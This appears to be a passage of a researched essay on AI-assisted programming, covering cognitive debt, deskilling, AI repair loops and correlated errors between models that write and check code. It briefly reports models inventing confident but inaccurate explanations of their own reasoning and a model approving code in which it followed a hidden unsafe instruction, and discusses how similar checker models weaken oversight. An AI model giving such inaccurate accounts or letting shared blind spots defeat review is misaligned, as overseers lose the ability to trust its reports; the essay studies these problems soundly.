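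Interacting systems may also have no common owner. In 2012 a routine software update left millions of Royal Bank of Scotland customers unable to withdraw money, and the bank had to fix the problem. But the "flash crash" of 2010, which took more than $1 trillion off American share indices for 36 minutes, came from algorithmic trading across a whole market. Zittrain proposes a public record of where society uses unexplained answers, and wants companies to deposit important datasets and algorithms where academics can study them.

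Failures can also be harder to learn from when no one can explain them. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI's Hidden Unpayable Intellectual Debt* contrasts AI failures with the CrowdStrike outage, which disabled 8.5 million devices. Engineers understood that software and quickly found the mistake, but the essay argues, "You can't debug a neural network." That claim is too strong, because OpenAI found the cause of ChatGPT's goblins, though it did not find a way to edit them out of a trained model.

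### Code that people could read

A language model is opaque even to researchers with full access to it, but a programmer can read the code it writes line by line, run it one step at a time and see what each instruction does. If nobody on a team understands the code, it is usually because nobody has taken the time. These two gaps in understanding need different remedies, though people often treat them as one. A team would still have to read its code if interpretability methods improved, and reading it would not show how the model produced it.

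A company can also have either gap without the other. A bank may run an opaque fraud detector inside software its engineers know thoroughly, and a start-up may own a clearly written program that none of its staff has read.

The two gaps do overlap when someone asks why code was written a certain way. A human author can often say which alternatives they rejected. An AI agent's working context is usually gone when the session ends, as one practitioner points out in Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues' *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a review of 76 sources, mostly articles by software developers. Another warns that a model asked later for its reasons may invent a confident-sounding explanation. Claude did something similar when it explained how it had added 36 and 59. So even a team that works out what the code does by reading it may never learn why it was written that way.

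### Cognitive debt

In 1985 the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers build a theory of a program as well as writing its text. He meant an understanding of how the program relates to the work it supports, why each part is there, and how it could change. The text and its documentation capture only some of this understanding. In Naur's view, a team that loses it has lost something essential, even if the team still has all the code.

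In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey (2026) applies Naur's idea to AI-assisted programming. One of her student teams had added features quickly for weeks, but by week eight simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how parts of the system were supposed to fit together.

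Storey distinguishes three kinds of debt, which a discount in the billing software can illustrate. If the agent has copied the discount rule into six places, the team has technical debt, a problem in the code, because it has to make every change six times. If nobody on the team knows about the six copies, the team has cognitive debt, a gap between what people understand and what they need to understand to maintain the system. If nobody wrote down that the discount was a temporary promise to one customer, the team has intent debt, because it has no record of the discount's purpose.

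These debts can make each other worse. If nobody recorded the discount's purpose, a new programmer can't learn it. A programmer who doesn't know about the six copies may change only five of them, which makes the code worse. AI tools may reduce technical debt by tidying code and writing tests, but increase cognitive debt by producing code faster than people can understand it. A team could then have cleaner code but be less able to change it.

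Storey concedes that no single developer ever understood all of a large system. Teams managed because enough people understood enough of it and knew whom to ask. Storey thinks the gap in understanding can now grow faster and is harder to notice. Warning signs include changes with surprising results, reluctance to touch parts of the code, and newcomers who can't get up to speed even with documentation.

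The model is a useful way to think about these problems, but Storey's article doesn't test it. Cognitive debt is also hard to measure, because how much a team needs to understand depends on changes that nobody has requested yet.

### Skills lost and skills never acquired

The worry is older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate routine work and leave people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over can be the hardest part of the job, and the more reliable the machine, the less practice people get. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant could draw on skills they had learned by running it by hand, but their successors would lack those skills. A developer in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues likewise says that supervising Claude takes the coding skills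 that overusing it may erode.

So experienced people may lose skills, and newcomers may never acquire them. The best-known evidence of loss comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 doctors at four Polish centres, which in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for detecting growths. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced the tool and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

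The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to a group that never used AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Zhou notes that the patients before and after differed in sex and use of sedation. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

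A newer trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with an AI tool. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used the tool and 27.2% after they stopped using it. This is reassuring but not decisive, because the 95% confidence interval for experienced doctors still allows a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish decline.

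The two studies also differed in that the Polish doctors still used AI on some days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Zhou mentions research in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when a detection tool was running. If the Polish doctors had got used to waiting for a prompt, the decline could reflect a habit that fades once doctors stop using the tool, rather than a lasting loss of skill.

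The evidence on skills never acquired is stronger, because it includes a randomised experiment. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50%, against 67% for the others, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. They did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on debugging questions, probably because people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them.

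Shen did the work in an Anthropic research programme and Tamkin is at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants and had no commercial reason to want this result. The quiz came right after the tasks, however, so the experiment doesn't show how long the gap lasts. The assistant's effect also depended on how people used it:

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
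|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

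These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions might have scored well anyway. It was also hard to keep participants from using AI in the trials before the main experiment. In one, 35% of those who were supposed to work without it used it anyway, and in another, about 25% did so despite an explicit warning.

### How well people know the code they produced

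A programmer may keep every general skill and still not understand a particular program. In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked 21 students to add user registration to a web application with about 250 files. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT. All the students then had to do a similar task, adding a login function, without AI or the internet. After each task they sketched the system's structure and answered questions about the code.

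The groups with and without ChatGPT showed no major difference in comprehension. The researchers then sorted the students into three types by how they worked. Self-sufficient developers understood the system and made the changes themselves. "Understanding-gated" developers planned the changes but needed AI to carry them out. "AI-steered" developers did well with AI but struggled to explain the system or to complete the second task alone.

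The researchers point out that an average can hide such differences. But they derived the three types from the same data they used to compare them, so the comparison can't show that AI caused the poor understanding. Weaker programmers may rely on AI more. At most, the study is evidence that some people never acquired the understanding, since it didn't test whether anyone had become worse.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) measured the gap more directly in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. Each of 35 participants wrote one short piece of code alone and another with a language model. The researchers planted errors in both, and in a third piece that the participant had never seen. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written alone, 80% in code they had produced with the model and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code.

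On these tasks, the model cut average writing time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15, and the later search for errors took only half a minute longer. But participants missed more errors, and they didn't use the time saved to check their work more thoroughly. "That's a problem for my future self," one of them said about code that had passed its tests. Each task involved a single function, and several participants expected the gap to grow with larger programs.

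The effects over several weeks are less clear. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) analysed 621 diary entries by 207 Swedish students who spent eight weeks building an app in teams. Some pasted in code that worked, then found they couldn't follow it when they needed to change it. Others got suggestions that didn't fit their project, stopped working through problems themselves, or failed to notice wrong answers. Ahmad calls one of these patterns atrophy, but the students were still learning, so they had probably never acquired much of what they lacked. Some students avoided the problem by rewriting AI-generated code until they understood it.

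The diaries show how a gap in understanding can build up, but not how often it does. They contain only what students chose to report, and Ahmad didn't test their comprehension. Ahmad does identify a plausible problem, which is that students often ask an AI because they lack the knowledge they would need to check its answer.

Most of this research also concerns chat assistants, which require people at least to describe the problem and apply the answer themselves. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment with 54 students in which those who built a website with a coding agent knew substantially less about their code than those who used a chatbot. As agents write a growing share of software, the chat experiments may understate the loss of understanding.

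### Ways to keep people's understanding

AI can also teach. It can immediately explain an unfamiliar function to someone who is stuck, and the participants in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who asked for explanations did about as well as the group without AI, or better. Results across education vary widely. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (Mahmoud, 2026) describes an analysis of many studies in science and technology subjects that found a benefit on average, but the benefit disappeared when the analysts corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. AI can also help people without teaching them. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, inexperienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of examinations with AI, up from 31.9%, but showed no significant improvement after the tool was removed.

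Another reply is that specialisation has always left most users ignorant of how their tools work. Few drivers can repair a gearbox, and few programmers read the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their code. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks every user should understand every tool, but drivers can go to a mechanic, and some engineers understand compilers. Anthropic's engineers, for example, tracked down the compiler bug that affected Claude. If an agent writes a program for one company and nobody there studies it, there may be no specialist who can help when it fails.

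Compilers also follow defined rules, while an agent has to guess what an ambiguous request means. If agents became as dependable as compilers, developers might reasonably leave most generated code unread. The companies would still need someone to decide whether the program did what they wanted.

Teams can also deliberately try to preserve understanding. Some developers in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues use a comprehension gate, a rule that nobody may add AI-generated code to a project until a person can explain it. In one version, the AI quizzes the developer and blocks the change until the answers are good enough. Other developers never generate more code than they can review in one sitting, or schedule regular walk-throughs of AI-written code. Storey recommends that developers explain code they did not write, so that knowledge spreads and gaps become visible.

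In their October 2026 review, Tavantzis and colleagues record what practitioners propose and have experienced. They do not test whether any of the practices work, but they call for such tests. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) likewise reports that no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom.

Some evidence from the classroom is encouraging. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026), two groups of novices did the same task with the same language model, but one group had to explain the generated code as they went along. Both groups produced working programs. When they later had to repair the code, the success rate was 38 percentage points higher in the group that had explained it.

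That is a large effect, but professionals work on bigger systems and under different pressures. A developer in a hurry could ask an AI for an explanation and repeat it without understanding it. A gate that works also slows the team to the speed at which people learn. At the billing company, it would cut the agent's output from 10,000 lines a week to 4,000, and managers with a deadline would have a strong reason to relax the gate.

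## When AI tools repair faults that AI tools introduced

If managers at the billing company relax the comprehension gate, some of the code that nobody has read will contain bugs. The staff could learn the code and fix it themselves, but they will probably ask the agent that wrote it, because it can start at once. The result is a repair loop, in which AI tools find and fix faults that AI tools introduced.

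### One fault, step by step

Suppose the discount rule that the agent copied into six places takes 10% off a $100 subscription. The company raises the discount to 15%, and the agent updates five of the copies but misses the one that calculates refunds. A second AI agent reviews the change. The five edited lines are correct and no test covers refunds, so the tests pass and the second agent approves the change.

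Three weeks later, an accountant notices that customers who paid $85 are getting $90 back. An engineer who has never read the refund code passes the complaint to the first agent, which adds a rule that no refund may exceed what the customer paid. Refunds drop to $85, the tests pass, and the engineer closes the case.

The sixth copy is still set to 10%. A year later the company cuts the discount to 5%, the agent again updates five copies, and customers who paid $95 get only $90 back. The added rule doesn't help, because the refund is now too small. The repair had removed the symptom but not the cause, which was harder to notice because refunds were correct for a year.

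A person could have stepped in at several points:

| Step in the loop | When a person could intervene | What the person would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changes the discount | Before accepting the change | That the rule exists in six places |
| A second agent reviews the change | When deciding what the review must cover | Which parts of the program depend on the discount, including parts the change doesn't touch |
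| The bug appears | When the complaint arrives | What a correct refund is, and who else got a wrong one |
| The agent diagnoses and patches it | Before accepting the patch | Why the refund was wrong, so as to tell the cause from the symptom |

The accountant caught the bug without reading any code, so people who know the business can still detect some faults. The engineer needs to understand the program to judge the patch, but nothing forces them to learn it. Programmers who work on unfamiliar code without AI have to understand it first. Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that this check disappears when a person only has to approve a change that has passed its tests. People are poor judges of how well they understand a mechanism, and language models write code that looks right even when it is wrong. Spinellis relies on psychological research about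 other tasks, but the argument fits the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, in which programmers missed more errors in code they had produced with a model than in code they had written alone.

### Teams that hand maintenance back to the agent

Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations who build software agents, and then surveyed 80 such builders. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees used agents in their daily work. One was using a coding agent to help improve that same agent, so an AI tool can be used to help repair itself.

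Interviewees described code changes of 10,000 or 20,000 lines, when a week's work used to be a few hundred. They also described colleagues who had given up trying to read such large changes. "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code," one interviewee said, adding that there was no choice but to keep going.

Some teams respond by handing maintenance back to AI. One interviewee said, "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it". The interviewee asks an agent to analyse and fix the bug, then runs regression tests to check that whatever worked before still works.

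In the survey, just over half of respondents (53.9%) rated this practice effective, the lowest share for any of the 12 practices. The highest, 83.8%, was for writing down recurring project knowledge in a form that agents can reuse. These figures measure opinion, not how many bugs agents repaired. The low rating is more telling because people who build agents for a living have some reason to think well of them.

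Lyu and colleagues write that handing maintenance back to AI leaves the cognitive debt, which they call comprehension debt, "bypassed rather than repaid". To repay it, someone would have to learn how the code works. The refund complaint gave the engineer a good reason to find out about the six copies, but the engineer handed it to the agent. When the next bug appears, the team will know no more than before and have more unread code, so the team depends on the agent a little more after each repair, even if every repair is good.

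The team also has limited means of checking the agent. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees said they had no reliable way to tell whether an agent's output was actually good, partly because existing tests may encode old or incomplete requirements. When a supplier updates the underlying model, the agent may also plan and act differently even though the team has changed nothing, so a repair tool that once worked well may become less reliable.

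One interviewee imagined that a team would stop maintaining code and instead keep the specifications and tests, having an agent generate the program again when needed. This idea got a rating of 67.1%. People would not have to read the code, but they would have to be sure that the specification was complete. For example, a regenerated billing program would handle refunds correctly only if someone had written down that a refund equals the price paid.

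The interviews show that teams hand maintenance back to agents, but not how often they do so or what happens to the code afterwards. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies, which tend to adopt agents early.

### What repeated revision does to code

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, tested what happens when a model repeatedly revises code without human review between rounds. They started with ten pieces of C and Java code, for tasks such as storing passwords and managing memory, in which analysis tools and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o then revised each piece ten times, with each version used as the input for the next.

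The researchers used four kinds of request to produce 400 revised versions of the code. Requests for new features led to 158 vulnerabilities, requests for speed to 124, and vague requests to make the code better to 67. Requests to improve security led to 38 vulnerabilities, seven of them critical.

After five rounds, critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%, though this can't be relative to the original code, which had none. Each version averaged about 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first round, 4.7 in rounds three to seven, and 6.2 in the last three. In one series of requests for faster code, the model first removed the checks that kept a program within its allotted memory. By round seven, it had written its own memory manager, which contained several serious errors.

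Only the security requests resemble repair. They produced a net improvement in 27% of rounds, mostly in the first three. In other rounds the model replaced standard encryption functions with its own versions or added layers of protection that didn't fit together.

The design made harm much easier to detect than benefit, because the original code had no known faults to fix, whereas a real repair loop starts with a fault that somebody has noticed. Shukla and colleagues describe their set-up as a worst case, since developers normally look at code between rounds. They tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current agents also run tests as they work. The experiment is good evidence that unattended revision can add faults, but it can't show whether today's agents add more than they remove.

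A larger study that did start with faulty code had milder results. Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, looked at Terraform, a language for setting up cloud services. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote configurations, and an ordinary program called Checkov tested them against a list of security rules. The models then had up to five attempts to correct any failures. Over 5,968 sequences, the share of checks that passed rose from 73% to 83.4% after the fourth repair, then fell to 82.6% after the fifth.

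Some repairs broke things that had worked. In 13.8% of the sequences, at least one check that had passed later failed. Many of these cases are ambiguous because one check can apply to several parts of a configuration. If a model reorganises two encrypted storage areas and one loses its encryption, the check passes for one and fails for the other. When Agyekum and Santos counted only checks that went from passing everywhere to failing everywhere, the rate fell to 3.3%. They consider this the defensible figure, though it leaves out real faults like the lost encryption in this example. The true rate of harm probably lies between the two figures.

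Checkov may explain part of the difference from the earlier experiment, because it gave the models a specific list of errors to correct. But such a list isn't always enough. Agyekum and Santos cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which 43.7% of GPT-4o's series of revisions had more vulnerabilities than the original code. When Chen's team used analysis tools to screen the revisions, the rate of latent degradation rose from 12.5% to 20.8%, possibly because such a screen lets through any revision whose new flaws the tools can't detect.

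People's repairs also introduce faults. Another study that Agyekum and Santos cite found that bug fixes had introduced 78 vulnerabilities at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. An agent's repairs are worth having if they remove more faults than they add.

### A company that doubled its output

Evidence from one software company is more favourable to AI. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers there and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI. The average active developer went from 21.2 changes a month to 44.3, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored.

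The share of changes that were reverts, which cancel an earlier change, fell slightly. If the new code had been much worse, the developers should have had to undo more of it.

The company achieved this with much less human checking per change. The number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers left a written comment on 21% of changes, down from 39%. The company therefore relied on one AI tool to write much of its code and another to check it, and He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality.

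How reassuring this is depends on whether reverts are a good measure. He and his colleagues warn that reverts miss defects, incidents and effects on later maintenance. A team reverts a change if it notices a fault, traces it to that change and finds undoing the change easier than repairing the fault. In the refund example, nobody traced the fault to the missed copy, and the engineer chose a patch, so no revert would appear in the records. Agents also make patching easier, so a team that uses them might revert less even if it made more mistakes.

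He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers made 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without AI, compared with 1.8 times as many changes overall. The developers may have been fixing old bugs they had never had time for, or new ones that AI had introduced. The researchers couldn't tell which because they had no access to the company's bug reports.

The study checked what developers worked on in the 7 and 14 days after an AI-authored change. Developers were no more likely to start a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This is evidence against the idea that AI-authored changes lead to a stream of quick repairs, but the check couldn't link a fix to the lines it corrected, and it would miss any fault that surfaced after 14 days.

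He and colleagues seem right to conclude that quality did not fall suddenly but that they cannot rule out some decline. Their result is better evidence than the GPT-4o experiment of whether AI-written code soon causes trouble in practice, because it comes from real work with newer tools. It is weaker evidence about ordinary companies, because the company studied had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. The gain in output was small and uncertain in the company's older code.

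Research on maintaining AI-assisted code is divided. Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, cite one study that linked AI adoption to more rework and reviewing, and a controlled experiment in which developers maintained AI-assisted code about as well as other code. Of the 137 software professionals they surveyed in Bangladesh, some said AI had helped them tidy and test their code, while others said it had caused extra work because it didn't fit the project.

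In that survey, 89.8% of respondents said they regularly verify AI-generated code. Records of developers' behaviour suggest that habits vary. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with such signs. That gap vanished when the analysis weighted the data by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among the most heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI can't explain the whole difference between them and other developers.

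### Finding faults faster than people fix them

An agent can find and fix a bug in the billing program within minutes, but across the software industry, finding and fixing have moved at different speeds. The public catalogue of security vulnerabilities gained 97,664 entries between January and mid-November 2026, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025, according to one count in Cornelißen (2026), *100.000 CVEs*. A researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, whose own count had already passed 100,000, attributed most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

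Many of the flaws in these figures are in code that people wrote, some of it before coding agents existed. The figures therefore do not show that software suddenly got worse, or that AI wrote the faulty code. When an AI tool finds an older flaw, the software's maintainers get a chance to fix it before an attacker uses it.

VulnCheck puts the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit at a steady 1.4% or so. At that rate, doubling the total from 48,150 to 97,664 also doubles the number exploited, from about 670 to nearly 1,370. Google's researchers, who count exploitation differently, recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, up from 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026) reported in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*.

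Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software, including the Linux kernel and the PostgreSQL database. By 2 November 2026, the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the people who maintain the software, some without an outside review, and knew of patches for 629.

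On 22 May, the same record listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches, according to a copy preserved by Openwall (2026). Over the next five months, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one rose from 1,499 to 4,458. The record gained between six and seven reported flaws for every additional patch. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the rest, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

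That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some of the reports will never need a patch. Anthropic's figure for real flaws includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix (*About this dashboard*, 2026). VulnCheck questioned an earlier version of the figure in September, noting that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates more entries than maintainers had fixed. It also cited the experience of the developer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool. Claude reported five vulnerabilities in curl, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was real.

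Someone has to sort such reports, and Anthropic calls human review the bottleneck. Organisations with paid staff have coped better. Techzine reported that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, and Anthropic noted in May that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. The slower projects could save time by letting agents write and approve the patches as well, but that would remove human reviewers, who caught the false alarms in curl.

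### When the loop settles and when it runs away

Whether a repair loop helps depends mainly on how many faults the tool can't detect and how many new ones each repair adds. In an invented example, a program has 100 faults. The tool misses 10% of any batch of faults, old or new, and repairs the rest. On average, every five repairs add one new fault.

In the first round, the tool sees and repairs 90 faults and adds 18. It can see 16.2 of those, and repairing them adds about 3.2 more. Each round is 0.18 times the size of the one before, so the total number of repairs is

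$$90\,(1+0.18+0.18^2+\dots)=\frac{90}{1-0.18}\approx110.$$

Those 110 repairs added about 22 faults, so the program has had about 122 in all. The tool did not detect 10% of them, so it reports that no faults are left when about 12 remain.

The loop has done well here, since 12 faults are far better than 100. More generally, if the program starts with $N$ faults, the tool misses a share $h$, and each repair adds $r$ new faults, the number that remain at the end is

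$$F=\frac{hN}{1-(1-h)\,r},$$

provided that $(1-h)r$ is less than 1. Keeping $N$ at 100 and $h$ at 10%, and varying only the number of faults that each repair adds, gives these results:

| New faults per repair | Repairs | Faults remaining | The tool's final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | None left |
| 0.2 | 110 | 12 | None left |
| 0.5 | 164 | 18 | None left |
| 0.8 | 321 | 36 | None left |
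| 1.0 | 900 | 100 | None left |
| 1.05 | 1,636 | 182 | None left |
| 1.2 | No end | Grows without limit | Never finishes |

If each repair introduces fewer than one new fault on average, the program ends up with fewer faults than it started with. At exactly one, the tool makes 900 repairs and leaves 100 faults, as many as it started with, none of which it can detect. Just above one, the loop still finishes but leaves the program with more faults than before. The loop diverges once each repair adds more than $1/0.9$, or about 1.11, new faults, because each round then produces more detectable faults than the last.

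A diverging loop is easy to notice because the list of bugs keeps growing, but someone who reads only the tool's final report can't tell whether 12 faults remain or 182. The number of repairs offers a clue. If a tool made 1,636 repairs to a program in which it first detected 90 faults, it was clearly introducing new faults and then repairing them.

The example assumes that all faults are equally serious and that the tool detects its own faults as well as it detects others. If it is worse at detecting its own, more will remain. In the Terraform study, the overall pass rate rose, which suggests that those models added less than one fault per repair, at least among the faults Checkov could detect. Neither that study nor the one of the 802 developers measured the share of faults that every tool missed.

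A company could estimate how many faults each repair adds by tracing later bugs back to the changes that caused them. The share of faults the tool misses is harder to measure, because they don't appear in its results. Engineers could plant faults in the program and check how many the tool finds, but, as in audits of models, planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones.

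## When the checker shares the errors of the system it checks

A repair tool may be worst at finding its own faults, because it may well overlook the same things when checking code that it overlooked when writing it. At the billing company, neither the agent that changed the discount nor the agent that reviewed the change looked at the refund code. A checker helps only to the extent that it makes errors on different cases from the system it checks.

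### What correlation costs

Suppose one model writes answers, another checks them, and each gets 10% of cases wrong. If their errors are independent, the checker fails on 10% of the writer's errors, just as it does on everything else, so both fail on 1% of cases. Correlated errors are errors that two systems make on the same cases more often than chance would predict. A coefficient $\rho$ measures this, with 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. If both systems fail at the same rate $p$, then

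$$P(\text{both fail})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the writer and the checker both fail on 5.5% of cases (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09). The checker now misses 55% of the writer's errors, although it is still right on 90% of cases overall. A company that tested it on randomly selected cases would measure that 90% and might never learn that it misses more than half of the writer's errors. In the earlier repair loop, with 100 faults and one new fault for every five repairs, a tool that missed 55% of faults would leave about 60 instead of 12.

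More checkers don't necessarily help. Suppose that on a random half of cases all the systems succeed or fail together, and that on the other half they fail independently. Any two of them then have a correlation of 0.5, and the chance that every system fails hardly falls after the second:

| Number of systems | All fail, independent errors | All fail, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
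| 2 | 1% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0005% |

### How alike models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. In a comparison of 71 models, they matched 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. In a comparison of 349 models on another set of questions, most with ten options, they matched 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance.

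These percentages describe the more dangerous kind of joint failure, in which both models give the same wrong answer. A checker that makes the same mistake as the system will approve it, whereas one that reaches a different wrong answer will at least object. The percentages are not values of $\rho$, because they leave out how often two models fail on the same question. Some of the matches may be harmless, since an answer key can contain mistakes, and some wrong options would mislead people too.

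Choosing a checker from another company reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In the smaller comparison, two models from the same company matched only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies, other things being equal. In the larger one, a shared company added about 7 points and a shared architecture about 8. More accurate models also matched more often, even after the researchers allowed for these factors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

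Simple agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two accurate models agree most of the time just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities that each model gives to each option. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. For questions with four options and accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, it is

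$$c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+\frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{3}.$$

Two models that are each 90% accurate would agree on 81.3% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 86%, $\kappa$ is 0.25. Two models that are each 50% accurate would agree on 33.3% by chance. If they actually agree on 50%, $\kappa$ is also 0.25. The two pairs are equally similar by this measure, though their raw agreement differs by 36 points.

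Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models to hard questions, without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Accuracy explains part of this, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 10 points higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions. A judge will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given that answer itself, so this pattern can arise without any bias toward the judge's own model family.

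The same study compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions accounted for little of this trend. The models that a company would most like to use as checkers may therefore be the least independent of one another. But both studies rely mainly on multiple-choice questions and on models from early 2025 or earlier, so their figures may not apply to the agents that write and review software today. Goel and colleagues also note that they found an association, and that testing for a cause would require making a model less similar to others without making it worse.

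### Models that mark their own work

Coding tools often have one model write a change and then review it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement in ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had the models rate the same piece of work in different settings. Sometimes the work appeared in a new conversation as a user's submission. Other times the model rated the work in the same reply where it wrote it, or in answer to a follow-up question.

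In one coding test, the researchers used the project's own tests to check whether each proposed change worked. A working change had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a faulty one when the model gave its ratings in a new conversation, 92% when it gave them after a follow-up question, and 89% when it gave them within the same reply. Rating changes in the same conversation raised the scores of faulty ones more than those of working ones. In another test, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve code in which it had followed a hidden instruction to do something unsafe. Letting the models reason for longer made no consistent difference.

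Telling a model that it had written the code hardly changed its rating. The bias came from the layout of the conversation, but in the coding test it largely disappeared when a model rated someone else's code in the same layout. Developers who test a checker on stored examples from other models will therefore measure something near 99%, but the checker will do worse when it checks its own work.

At least for short tasks like these, the remedy is to copy the work into a new conversation before asking for a review. Khullar and colleagues did not test long sessions in which an agent makes hundreds of changes. A new conversation removes only this bias, and the model still has the same gaps in its knowledge as when it wrote the code.

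Newer models also fall short on realistic work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gives models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, and grades the results by the standards it applies to people. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the group tested those two models and four others in November 2026, and none met the standard. A model with a poor sense of what matters in a task could make the same misjudgment when doing the work and when reviewing it, even if the review happens in a new conversation.

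### Shared ancestry

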